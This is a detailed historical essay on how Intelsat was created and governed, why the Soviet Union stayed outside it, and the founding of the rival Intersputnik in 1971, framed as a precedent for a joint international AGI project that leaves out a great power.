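# Intersputnik: the Soviet-led rival to Intelsat, and what it suggests about a joint AI project that leaves out a great power

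## How communications satellites work and how Intelsat began

Intersputnik is a satellite communications organisation that the Soviet Union and eight allied states founded in Moscow in 1971. It was the Soviet-led counterpart to Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 under American leadership. Intelsat owned a global system of communications satellites until it was privatised in 2001. Some people who design institutions for artificial intelligence see Intelsat as a model for a multinational project to build advanced AI, as in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intersputnik is a precedent for what a great power outside such a project might do.

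### The satellite link

A communications satellite is a relay. A call from New York to London travels over ordinary telephone lines to an earth station, a ground installation with a large dish antenna for exchanging signals with the satellite. The station combines the call with many others on a radio beam, at a frequency of about 6 gigahertz in the early Intelsat system, and aims the beam at the satellite. A transponder on the satellite receives the signal, now very faint, amplifies it, shifts it to about 4 gigahertz and sends it back to Earth. Without the shift, the satellite's own transmission would drown out the incoming one. An earth station in Britain receives the beam, separates out the call and passes it to the local network. The reply travels back the same way. If the satellite is 36,000 kilometres up, each trip takes about a quarter of a second, so a caller waits about half a second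 longer than usual for an answer.

A television signal follows the same path but uses far more of the satellite's capacity. Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, could carry either 240 telephone circuits or one black-and-white television channel, according to the European Space Agency's *28 June*.

Some early experiments used what NASA called passive satellites, which had no transponder and reflected signals like a mirror. They had no electronics to fail, but they required very powerful transmitters and very sensitive receivers on the ground. Active satellites, which carried transponders, reduced the demands on ground equipment but did not eliminate them. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history for NASA, the first active satellites transmitted with as little as one watt, and their earth stations needed dishes 100 feet across and supercooled amplifiers, and cost up to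 $10 million each in 1960 dollars.

Intelsat's members jointly owned only the space segment, meaning the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Earth stations belonged to the countries or companies that built them, so even a power with a monopoly on satellites needed other governments' consent before anyone could place a call.

### Geostationary and Molniya orbits

Intelsat and the Soviet Union put their satellites in different orbits. A geostationary satellite circles above the equator at a height of 35,780 kilometres, where it completes an orbit in exactly the time the Earth takes to rotate. It therefore appears stationary from the ground, and an earth station's dish needs little adjustment once it is pointed at the satellite. One such satellite serves almost a third of the Earth's surface, according to Pelton (2025) in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial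 Space Communications Industry*. Three of them, over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, make a global system, an arrangement that the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945.

Geostationary satellites serve the far north and south poorly. At 70 degrees latitude, the satellite is only about 11 degrees above the horizon, even for a station on the same longitude, and beyond about 81 degrees it never rises. A low beam passes through more atmosphere, and hills can block it. This is a drawback for a country with settlements along the Arctic coast.

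The Molniya orbit, named after the Soviet satellites that used it from April 1965, avoids the problem. It is a long ellipse, steeply tilted to the equator, that a satellite completes in about twelve hours. The satellite climbs to about 40,000 kilometres over the northern hemisphere, then makes a quick, low pass over the south. It moves slowest at the far end of the ellipse, so it spends most of each orbit high over the north and is usable there for perhaps eight hours at a time. Round-the-clock service to that region therefore needs at least three satellites, whereas three geostationary satellites can serve nearly the whole inhabited world. Each earth station also needs a steerable antenna to follow one satellite and then swing to the next.

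In return, the Molniya orbit gives excellent reception in the north, but it gives very little in the south. This made it a sensible choice for a domestic Soviet network but a poor one for a worldwide service. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a secret memorandum since declassified, judged that Molniya satellites gave good coverage only of the northern hemisphere, and that most of Asia, Africa and South America would need a geostationary satellite.

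### American motives and the 1962 Act

The geostationary orbit was not the obvious choice in the United States either. In 1960 AT&T, which ran most American telephone service and nearly all of the country's international calls, asked the federal regulator for permission to launch an experimental satellite, with a working system to follow soon after. Its engineers favoured medium-altitude orbits, which were easier to reach with the rockets of the day. Satellites in these orbits cross the sky quickly, so a working system would have needed dozens of them and expensive tracking antennas. Whalen writes that the government had no policy in place when AT&T made its request.

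Prestige was one of several reasons officials did not leave the matter to AT&T. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and led in heavy rockets, but American firms were well ahead in the electronics that made a satellite useful. Grosselin, in a history of early American space policy, traces the idea of recovering prestige through practical satellites to a 1958 National Security Council memorandum. The idea became urgent in April 1961, when the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit. Two days later, President John F. Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. The resulting report recommended a Moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy proposed both to Congress in May.

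The US government also wanted influence in developing countries. Whoever brought them satellite links would have some say over the news and entertainment that reached them. According to Forethought, American aims included keeping these countries out of the communist camp and drawing their economies away from the former colonial powers. AT&T's plan did little to advance these aims. Most overseas telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had no strong commercial reason to serve Africa or South Asia, and its design called for earth stations that poorer countries could hardly afford. Officials also disliked the prospect of another AT&T monopoly, and the State Department did not want a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments on such an important matter.

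Congress argued over who should own the system. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership and filibustered against private ownership, while Senator Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies in charge. The compromise was the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which Kennedy signed on 31 August. It committed the United States to building a commercial system with other countries and singled out "economically less developed countries and areas" for attention. The interest in the developing world was therefore written into law as well as being part of officials' private strategy.

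The Act also provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private, for-profit company that would hold the American share. Half its stock was for telecommunications companies and half for the public. Each group elected six directors, and the President appointed three more. No telecommunications company could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could invest heavily but not take control. The President was to supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments. COMSAT was formed in February 1963 with no staff or money. In June 1964 it raised about $196 million by selling shares, enough by Whalen's estimate to pay for dozens of medium-altitude satellites. It instead chose a geostationary design from Hughes Aircraft, partly because of cost.

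### The interim agreements

The United States decided to include other countries before it had worked out how. Forethought stresses that it faced little foreign pressure to do so, since it had the technology and money to go ahead alone. That seems right about the decision to share, but less so about the form the sharing took. According to Pelton, who worked for COMSAT in the 1960s, American officials first envisaged a series of bilateral deals, but the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. They had little other leverage. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that European technology was not good enough.

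The United States deliberately kept the group of negotiators small. Within a month of the Act, it had ruled out going through the United Nations or inviting developing countries. It expected the Soviet Union to stall any talks at the UN and most members to demand equal votes for every state. But it insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to offset the European bloc. The parties met in Rome in February 1964, finished in Washington that July and opened the agreements for signature on 20 August.

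Governments signed one agreement, and the organisations that would invest in and operate the system signed another, because these organisations ranged from the British Post Office to private companies such as COMSAT. The two agreements set up a "single global commercial communications satellite system" and made COMSAT its manager, under a committee of the larger investors. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join later. The agreements were interim. The Europeans accepted terms that favoured the United States on the promise of a new negotiation, which led to the definitive agreements of 1971.

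### How the votes worked

The committee used weighted voting. Each signatory's quota set its share of the costs and satellites and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimated telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls of over 2,000 kilometres, so calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American figure.

COMSAT's quota was 61.0 per cent, according to the annex to the agreements, which is reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The nineteen quotas listed there add up to exactly 100. Among later accounts, the CIA memorandum also gives 61 per cent, but Forethought gives 60.1.

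The difference is small, but it determines whether the United States could lose its majority. When a new country joined, every existing quota shrank in proportion, but the agreement capped the combined original quotas of all newcomers at 17 per cent. The founders could therefore never fall below 83 per cent of their starting shares. For the United States the floor was 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, just over half. If it had started at 60.1, the floor would have been 49.9. Forethought gives the American minimum as 50.5, which fits a start at 61 but not at 60.1.

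| | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers filled their 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary business needed only a simple majority, so COMSAT could carry a vote alone, provided that members with at least 8.5 votes between them were present to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the charges for use, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. At the start that meant 73.5 votes, which gave the United States a veto, since all the other members together had only 39.

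It also meant that the United States had to win over at least one European member. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes, and the other four had to come from Europe. If the European members voted together, they could block anything on the list.

They could not block everything for ever. If the committee had failed to agree for sixty days on the type of satellite for the global system, or on a budget item, contract or launch needed for the first phases of the programme, the United States needed only 8.5 extra votes instead of 12.5. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) together had exactly 8.5, so with all three on its side the United States could go ahead over the objections of every European member. Britain, the second-largest investor, had 8.4 votes, a tenth of a vote too few to supply the margin by itself.

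The second column of the table shows how the balance would shift as membership grew. The thresholds stayed fixed while the founders' votes shrank, so the three non-European allies could no longer supply 8.5 votes by themselves. But newcomers with 17 votes could supply the full 12.5, and Europe would then lose its power to block decisions. Although members could have forced decisions on one another, Forethought reports that they made most of them unanimously, as the agreement required them to try to do. Still, the terms clearly put the United States in charge, and weighted voting was among the Soviet Union's main objections to joining.

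### From Early Bird to global coverage

NASA launched Early Bird for COMSAT on 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the signing. Commercial service between North America and Europe began on 28 June. According to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary chronology, the satellite raised transatlantic telephone capacity by nearly two-thirds. It was also the only way to send live television across the Atlantic. Early Bird tested whether a geostationary satellite could handle commercial telephone traffic, and after it worked, COMSAT had little reason to go back to medium altitudes.

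Covering the rest of the globe took longer than planned. The 1964 agreement had set a target of late 1967 for basic worldwide coverage. In October 1966 a motor fault kept the first satellite of the second series out of its intended orbit, and full-time service over the Pacific had to wait for the next one, in January 1967. In September 1968 a safety officer destroyed the rocket carrying the first satellite of the third series after it veered off course. Coverage was complete on 1 July 1969, after controllers moved a later satellite in that series from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean. Nineteen days later some 500 million people watched the first Moon landing, many of them via Intelsat's satellites.

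## Why the Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat, 1961–1966

The Soviet Union had no share in the satellites that carried the Moon landing. According to the CIA's 1972 memorandum, it was invited to join Intelsat in 1964. If so, it declined. But by then the United States had nearly finished negotiating the agreement with other countries, and American officials had timed their talks with Moscow so that it could change very little. The Soviet Union would have had about half of one per cent of the votes.

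### The approaches of 1963 and the talks in Geneva

American officials approached Moscow four times in 1963. In February they sent a note suggesting exploratory talks. In the autumn they sounded out Soviet delegates at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference on space frequencies. The American ambassador raised the subject with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in November, and diplomats tried again at the United Nations in December. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for the February 1964 meeting with the Europeans in Rome, lists these approaches and notes that none had brought a positive reply. If the Europeans asked, the delegates could say that a single global system implied Soviet participation and that the United States thought this desirable. But the United States would not let Soviet reluctance or fruitless talks delay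 the system.

William Gilbert Carter, for a time the only State Department official working full-time on space communications, described much the same policy in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985). He recalled that the United States hoped the Russians would join and that it would not knowingly do anything to prevent this. But he also said the whole project was urgent because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. A project with that motive seems unlikely to have waited long for Moscow or offered it an equal part.

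Carter's account also suggests how the Soviet Union ended up outside the founding group without anyone vetoing it. Some of his colleagues favoured a forum like the UN, but his own bureau thought that would turn into a "debating society". Officials instead looked for the countries whose participation the system needed to cover its costs. A country with little international telephone traffic did not meet that test, even if it had good rockets.

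In February 1964 the Soviet Union finally agreed to talks. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, suspected that the American negotiations with Europe had prompted the change. He advised the Secretary of State to wait until June, when those negotiations should be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal", according to an editorial note in the State Department's published documents. In April a Soviet diplomat asked the president of COMSAT how the negotiations with the Europeans were going, and mentioned hearing them called a "telephone war".

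American negotiators planned to meet the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia in London on 12–13 and 18–20 June, according to a position paper cited by Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*. An American team met the Soviet delegation in Geneva on 15 June, between the two sessions. Chayes seems to have wanted the Soviet Union to join after the main terms were secure. He was probably not trying to keep it out for good, since he would hardly have proposed talks otherwise.

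Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences led the six-man delegation. He said he had assumed since his 1962 talks with NASA's Hugh Dryden that joint work would lead to a global system, once both sides had done experiments. He had some reason to think so. NASA launched Echo II, a balloon that reflected radio signals, in January 1964, and two days later Blagonravov announced that Soviet stations were tracking it, according to *The Partnership*, a history of the Apollo–Soyuz project. But the Soviet Union did not yet have a communications satellite. When the Americans asked about its experiments, the delegates mentioned only television from the Vostok spacecraft.

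COMSAT's representatives presented their technical plans in the morning and their organisational plans in the afternoon. The Americans ended the day by explaining why it was "inevitable" that the country that had pioneered the technology would have the main influence in the early years, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. Nobody had yet mentioned the discussions with the Europeans.

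The State Department's published documents from February to July 1964 record talks but no formal invitation. The CIA mentioned one eight years later but gave no details. It may have meant only the agreements, which opened for signature nine weeks after the Geneva meeting and which the Soviet Union, as an ITU member, was free to sign. The telegram covers only the first day in Geneva and records Soviet complaints but no counter-proposal.

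A separate American negotiation could have made Soviet membership almost unthinkable. Through the first half of 1964, the Defense Department and COMSAT discussed a shared system in which the American military would use about half of each satellite's capacity. To join, the Soviet Union would have had to invest in a system that carried American military traffic. Swedish and Austrian officials reportedly said they could not take part in such a system. According to State Department documents, General James O'Connell, the President's adviser on telecommunications, warned that it might drive other countries away and make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The military built its own satellites instead.

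### Resolution 1721

In Geneva the Soviet delegates based their case on Resolution 1721, which the United States had sponsored and the UN General Assembly had adopted on 20 December 1961. Part D held that satellite communication should be available to all nations "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". The delegates argued that the American plan discriminated, and so violated both the resolution and the Communications Satellite Act of 1962.

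The Soviet side's main example was the treatment of latecomers. Under the plan, the organisation could set the terms for any country that joined after the first six months, and the Soviets thought it might impose harsh ones on countries that could not yet afford to take part. The Soviets also pointed out that radio frequencies belonged to everyone. Chayes replied that harsh terms would violate the agreements and American law, and stressed the President's authority over COMSAT.

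The Americans understood discrimination as a matter of access to the satellites, while the Soviet delegates understood it as a matter of control over them. Slotten notes that countries that chose not to join could still lease channels. The American reading fits the wording of Part D better, since it covers who can use satellite communication and leaves votes and ownership open. But the Soviet worry about latecomers was reasonable, because the founders were dividing most of the votes among themselves while many countries did not yet have the means to join.

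The Soviet Union had been in a stronger position the previous autumn, when the United States needed the ITU conference to assign frequencies for commercial satellites. Each country had one vote, and Carter told Seavey that the Soviet Union controlled "a fair number" of votes. The conference assigned the frequencies anyway. By June the Soviet delegates could only ask why the Americans were planning a system around frequencies they held temporarily.

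### Half of one per cent

Moscow objected mainly to weighted voting. By the CIA's figures, the Soviet Union would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes in 1964, a quarter of Japan's share, against 61 per cent for the United States. A seat on the governing committee required a quota of at least 1.5 per cent, held alone or combined with other signatories, so the Soviet Union would have needed partners to be represented.

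The CIA did not explain how it arrived at 0.5, but a low figure is unsurprising under a formula based on telephone traffic, because the Soviet Union had little international traffic and its long-distance needs were domestic. Negotiators counted long domestic calls for the United States, but doing the same for the Soviet Union might have added little, even though Moscow and Vladivostok are some 6,400 kilometres apart. The CIA's *Recent Trends in Soviet Satellite Communications* (1970) noted that the regions east of the Urals had few high-capacity lines to carry such calls. This shortage made satellites attractive to the Soviet Union, but it also limited the traffic that would have earned it votes.

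The formula gave little weight to television, which was what the Soviet government mainly wanted satellites for. Soviet delegates raised this twice on the first day in Geneva, once about the satellites' planned capacity and again about the American majority. Their concern was probably sincere, although the embassy called it "alleged". According to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*, the Soviet Ministry of Communications had proposed relaying colour television from space as early as January 1959. By June 1961, the president of the Academy of Sciences had made clear in a public statement that television took priority over point-to-point links.

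A formula that counted all the satellite capacity a country used, including for domestic traffic, would have given the Soviet Union a good deal more than half a per cent. In 1969 the Soviet domestic network relayed about 50 hours of television a week. Since one television channel filled the whole of Early Bird, that equals about 71 telephone circuits in constant use, or 30 per cent of the satellite. The comparison is rough because it uses a later year and a different satellite.

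Joining Intelsat would not have given the Soviet Union a veto. Even if it had taken the whole 17 per cent allowed to newcomers, the United States would have kept its majority and, with European support, could have passed any measure over Soviet objections. Only a change to the cap or the voting rules could have changed this, and by June 1964 the founders had almost finished writing both.

Western European countries, like the United States, wanted weighted votes in Intelsat. Slotten points out that they gained more from weighting than most of the world did, and Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model. The Soviet Union later accepted weighted voting in Inmarsat, the maritime satellite organisation, where Downing reports that it took a 14 per cent stake, second only to the American one. It apparently objected more to the results of Intelsat's formula than to the principle of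 weighting.

### The single system and the ITU rule

Soviet authorities also objected to the clause on a single global system, which they saw as hostile to other systems such as their own. They were right about American intentions. In their paper for the Rome meeting, American officials wrote that they wanted one commercial system "rather than competing systems" and that it should reflect American political and technological leadership.

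The clause could not stop a non-member from launching satellites, and the Soviet Union launched one eight months after the agreements opened for signature. But it might have constrained the Soviet Union as a member. Forethought reads the interim agreements as ruling out regional systems. If so, Moscow would have had to give up any plan to share its satellites with its allies. Soviet delegates had said in Geneva that they expected to have a communications satellite, so the restriction was a practical reason to stay out.

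Moscow objected that Intelsat admitted only ITU members, which kept out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China. Soviet officials said the rule had been written to exclude those countries. The rule had a practical basis, because countries agree on radio frequencies through the ITU. But its effect was one-sided, since West Germany, South Vietnam and South Korea were all members and the government on Taiwan held China's seat.

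The ITU rule does little to explain why the Soviet Union itself stayed out. Of the eight allies that later founded Intersputnik with it, the rule barred only East Germany, yet the other seven did not join Intelsat in these years either. The voting shares and the terms for latecomers appear in the State Department's telegram on the first day in Geneva, but the ITU rule and the single system do not.

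Soviet officials also denounced Intelsat as a capitalist venture controlled by American business. This was partly propaganda, but COMSAT, which managed the system, was a private company. In Geneva, Soviet delegates asked whether governments themselves or bodies they appointed would make the agreements, and in the end both did.

### Molniya-1 and Orbita

These terms were easier to refuse because the Soviet Union did not need Intelsat. It launched its first Molniya-1 satellite on 23 April 1965, seventeen days after Early Bird. Each Molniya-1 could relay either 60 two-way telephone conversations, a quarter of Early Bird's capacity, or one television channel at a time. The satellites used frequencies between 800 and 1,000 megahertz, far below Intelsat's 4 and 6 gigahertz, so a station built for one system could not switch to the other just by re-aiming its dish. COMSAT (1965) discussed compatible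 earth stations that December in a paper for a White House group on satellite service to poorer countries.

The satellites mainly carried television from Moscow to a network of ground stations called Orbita, which opened in 1967 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. An Orbita station could receive one television channel but could not transmit. Two larger stations, at Moscow and Vladivostok, could both send and receive, and handled telephone and telegraph traffic between the two cities. The network had 20 Orbita stations at the end of 1967 and 29 by mid-1970, with eight more under construction.

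Many of the stations were in thinly populated areas east of the Urals, where few land lines could carry television. CIA analysts thought that the leadership valued television as centrally controlled propaganda, but that it may have chosen these places more to make life there less unattractive. Intelsat could have provided little of this service in the 1960s. Two of the stations, at Murmansk and Norilsk, were too far north for good geostationary reception, and until 1969 Intelsat had no satellite over the Indian Ocean, the natural position for serving Siberia.

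The CIA estimated that the Soviet Molniya-1 programme had cost $700 million to $750 million by mid-1970, based on what it would have cost to duplicate in the United States. That was more than three times what COMSAT had raised to build a global system. Most of the Soviet money went on satellites and rockets, at about $33 million for each successful launch. The satellites did not last long, probably because of poor quality control and repeated passes through the Van Allen radiation belts. Probably only four or five of the 14 that had reached orbit since 1965 were still working. An Orbita ground station cost $1 million to $1.5 million, compared with $4 million to $6 million for a standard Intelsat station, which could transmit as well as receive.

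The Soviet government would have needed most of this network even as a member of Intelsat, which offered mainly international telephone circuits. CIA analysts also judged that the satellites had brought television to remote areas for a fraction of the cost of cables or microwave links. By staying out, the Soviet Union therefore avoided the cost of membership and gave up little that it wanted at home.

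Staying outside Intelsat left Moscow without an international system to offer other countries. In April 1965, the month of the first Molniya-1 launch, Premier Alexei Kosygin invited the leaders of the other socialist states to work together on "long-distance radio communications and television", according to Downing. Two years later the Soviet government gave them a draft proposal for Intersputnik.

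## The two treaties of 1971 and their voting rules

The Soviet government presented its draft in April 1967, at a conference it had called on space cooperation among the socialist countries. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Cuba and Mongolia initialled it, but it took another four and a half years to become a treaty. Over much the same period, Intelsat's members were replacing the interim agreements of 1964, as the founders had promised. Both groups had to decide how much say to give the country that supplied the rockets. Intelsat's members reduced the American vote but still tied votes to use of the system. Although their organisation could not operate without Soviet satellites, the Soviet Union and its allies gave every state one vote.

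### The Intersputnik draft, 1967–1971

Working groups met in Sofia in October 1967 and in Budapest in June 1968, where the delegates accepted a draft agreement as a basis for further study. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union gave the Budapest meeting a planning paper that set out three stages but no dates. Members would begin with research and design, then test a few ground stations with Molniya satellites, and finally run a regular service, mainly through geostationary satellites.

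In August 1968 eight of the nine governments submitted the draft to the UN Secretary-General, for circulation at a UN conference on outer space in Vienna. East Germany, which was not a UN member, did not join them. The conference ran from 14 to 27 August, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1968), and Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. The CIA places the draft's submission during the conference but before the invasion. If that is right, the sponsors submitted it at most a week before four of them (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland) sent troops into Czechoslovakia, which was also a sponsor. The Soviet Union told the UN Security Council (1968) that the Czechoslovak government had requested the troops.

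Soviet diplomats continued to promote Intersputnik as a partnership of equals. On 17 December 1968, the Soviet delegate told a UN General Assembly committee that it was "based on democratic principles" and that only cooperation among states "on an equal footing" could bring results (United Nations, *First Committee, 1644th Meeting*, 1968).

Between then and June 1971, working groups met in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Romania and Poland. Counting Sofia and Budapest, each of the six East European allies had now hosted a meeting, and CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union had arranged this to show that the members were equal. The text changed little after 1968. The analysts singled out the addition of legal personality, which allowed the organisation to sign contracts and own property. The nine governments signed in Moscow on 15 November 1971.

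### The Intelsat renegotiation, 1967–1971

The interim agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States proposed an outline on 3 October 1967, which is preserved in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The committee reported in December 1968, and the United States opened a conference of members in Washington on 24 February 1969.

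Intelsat had grown from a small group of mostly rich countries to 67 members. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, later told the COMSAT History Project that this larger membership was more interested in making Intelsat a truly international organisation. Speeches in the Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I* (1969) support his account. Canada wanted an assembly of all governments, a smaller governing body and a management body that would be "an integral part of the Organization", which would have taken management away from COMSAT. The Swiss delegate pointed out that about half the members of the ITU had been unable to join on the existing terms.

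Separate regional systems were harder to agree on. *INTELSAT Conference* (O'Malley and O'Connell, 1968), a set of White House memoranda from November 1968, reports that the Europeans wanted any compact group of countries with economic or cultural ties to have the right to build one. The group would consult Intelsat first but would not need its approval. France wanted to go much further and turn Intelsat into a coordinator of three regional systems: one for the Americas, one for Europe and Africa, and one for Asia. Malaysia opposed all regional systems. Its delegate argued that a few rich countries would take the profitable traffic and leave the poor ones to pay for the global system.

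The first conference ended in March 1969 without a text. A preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow down the proposals, and a second conference followed in February and March 1970. Forethought credits Japan and Australia with the compromise that allowed the negotiations to progress. A working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft, and a final conference opened on 14 April 1971 and agreed the text in May. Governments could sign from 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim agreements opened for signature, and the new terms took effect on 12 February 1973.

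### Whether the Soviet draft won concessions

Some of the changes matched Soviet complaints. Intelsat gained an assembly in which every government had one vote, and COMSAT lost its position as manager. Soviet influence is also possible because the sponsors had published their draft six months before the Washington conference opened.

But Intelsat's members wanted these changes for their own reasons, and the ideas were older than Intersputnik. As the Swiss delegate reminded the conference, the 1964 agreement had already required the governing committee to consider a permanent organisation with a general conference and an international staff. The committee had then unanimously recommended an assembly, a governing body and a management body.

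In the White House memoranda, General O'Connell wrote that the United States had conceived the assembly so that smaller members with no voice on the governing committee could develop "some sense of participation". He compared it to a shareholders' meeting. He also worried that votes there might not be in proportion to members' use of the satellites, and that members could then take decisions that hurt the largest user. He did not mention Intersputnik when discussing the assembly.

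O'Connell opposed launching satellites for regional systems, and one of his arguments was that a looser policy would give the Soviet Union "a distinct advantage" in developing Intersputnik. He expected a Soviet geostationary satellite over the Indian Ocean that could serve 90 per cent of the Soviet population as well as India, Egypt, Madagascar and Cambodia. He thought the Soviet Union would dominate the Asian system under the French plan. The Soviet draft seems to have hardened opinion, at least in his office, against the regional systems that the Europeans wanted. COMSAT was less worried, and one of its officials recommended voting for the European proposal.

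O'Connell's office also seems to have thought the Soviet satellite was closer to launch than it was. His colleague J. J. O'Malley described it as Intersputnik's first stage, but the paper the Soviet Union had taken to Budapest that June left geostationary satellites until last. No Soviet geostationary satellite had flown by May 1972.

European pressure explains the outcome better. Forethought reports that both sides in 1964 had expected American technological dominance to decline, giving the Europeans more bargaining power in the second negotiation. The many newer members added to the pressure. The Soviet Union got nothing on issues where it had no allies inside Intelsat. For example, new members still had to belong to the ITU, a rule that did not affect existing members because they all belonged already. At most, Intersputnik's offer of equal votes may have helped the Swiss argument that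 Intelsat needed terms more countries could accept.

### Intelsat's definitive agreements

The main treaty appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). It divided the governance of Intelsat among three bodies. Governments met every two years as the Assembly of Parties, which considered long-term policy and decided on amendments. The signatories, which had invested in the system, met every year to set general rules on charges, earth stations and the allotment of capacity. Under the treaty, each signatory had one vote in this Meeting of Signatories, as each government did in the Assembly, although Forethought's summary describes the signatories' votes there as weighted.

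The Board of Governors held most of the power. It had about twenty members, met at least four times a year, approved plans, budgets and contracts, and set the actual charges. A signatory with a large enough investment had its own governor, and smaller signatories could combine their shares to get one. Any five small signatories from the same region could also share a governor, however little they had invested, up to a limit of five such governors. The United States had suggested something similar in June 1968.

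On the Board, votes still depended on use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. The other governors divided any excess equally. If American use had earned 52 per cent of the votes on a board of twenty, the United States would have kept 40 per cent, and the other nineteen governors would each have gained about 0.63 of a percentage point. Small users would have gained most in relative terms, since a governor with 1 per cent would have risen to 1.63 and one with 10 per cent to 10.63.

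An important decision of the Board needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, since the others had only 60 per cent. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could overrule it, so to be sure of blocking a decision it now needed three other governors on its side.

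The cap had more effect on what the United States could pass. In 1964 it needed another 12.5 votes for an important decision, about a third of the other members' votes. Under the new rules it needed another 26.7, or 44 per cent of the others' votes, and the support of at least three other governors. It also could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone.

COMSAT's management ended in steps. The company kept a contract for technical and operational work until February 1979, six years after the treaty took effect. A director-general who answered to the Board was to take charge by the end of 1976. He had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so COMSAT could still compete for some of it.

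### Separate systems and American rockets

Intelsat's members kept the aim of a single global system in the preamble, but Article XIV set out how a member could build a separate one. A member planning a domestic system had to consult the Board about technical compatibility. A member planning an international system had to consult the Assembly, which would also consider whether the plan would do "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to give its findings "in the form of recommendations". Systems built solely for national security were exempt.

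A recommendation could not stop anyone from building a satellite, but most members had no way to launch one themselves. O'Connell had called launch services the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat, and the government was already using them for that purpose. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, provided it was experimental. A French official complained that the American definition of "experimental" seemed to exclude regular government traffic.

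By 1970 the United States had reason to be more generous, because it wanted European money for the space programme that would follow Apollo and hoped Europe would give up developing its own rockets. In October U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the Europeans that the United States would launch their communications satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding, even if the United States had voted against them. COMSAT objected. In January 1971 Johnson told COMSAT's president, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, that the government would now back a stricter reading, under which the sponsors of a regional system needed the support of two-thirds of the Assembly.

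Intelsat had 83 members by May 1972, so a two-thirds majority took 56 votes if all of them voted. On the looser reading, opponents needed 56 votes for a negative finding, so 28 friendly governments could prevent one. On the stricter reading, the sponsors needed 56 votes, so 28 opponents could stop them. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that a plan the United States opposed would get two-thirds.

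He wanted the negotiators to settle the matter in the treaty or in the record of the talks. The final article does not say what happens if no recommendation gets two-thirds, so the Europeans could claim the right to go ahead. But although the United States gave up votes in 1971, it kept its control over launches, and its reading prevailed as long as the Europeans needed American rockets.

### The Intersputnik agreement

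The Soviet-led treaty is much shorter. It appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on the Establishment of the "Intersputnik" International System* (1971). Article 2 made Intersputnik an "open international organization". Any government could join by declaring that it shared the organisation's goals and accepted its obligations. The governing Board was only to "take note" of these declarations, which suggests that existing members could not vote to keep a country out. The treaty did not require members to belong to the ITU, so East Germany could be a founder.

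Under Article 4, Intersputnik could own its satellites or lease them from members that had them. As in Intelsat, the earth stations belonged to the countries or agencies that used them. Article 5 divided the work into three stages, which were rather different from those in the Budapest paper. Until the end of 1973, members would experiment with channels that the Soviet Union would provide free of charge on its satellites. They would then lease channels on members' satellites. Commercial operation would begin when the members judged it economically advisable to own or lease a full set of satellites and control equipment. The article gave no date for this last stage and did not mention geostationary satellites. Under Article 6, "Members which possess appropriate facilities" would launch the satellites on terms agreed with the organisation, and the Soviet Union was the only member that had such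 facilities.

Article 12 of the Intersputnik agreement gave each member one representative and one vote on the Board. The chairmanship rotated in Russian alphabetical order. The Board was to seek unanimity, but two-thirds of all members could pass a decision, so staying away had the same effect as voting no. A member that had not supported a decision could opt out of it by submitting a written reservation. Intelsat members had no such right to opt out of ordinary decisions.

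Under Article 13, the Board elected a director-general for a four-year term to run day-to-day work. He was to act on "the principles of undivided authority", meaning that he did not share power with a committee. His deputy had to come from a different country. The CIA noted that he combined the jobs that Intelsat, in its transitional period, divided between a secretary-general and COMSAT.

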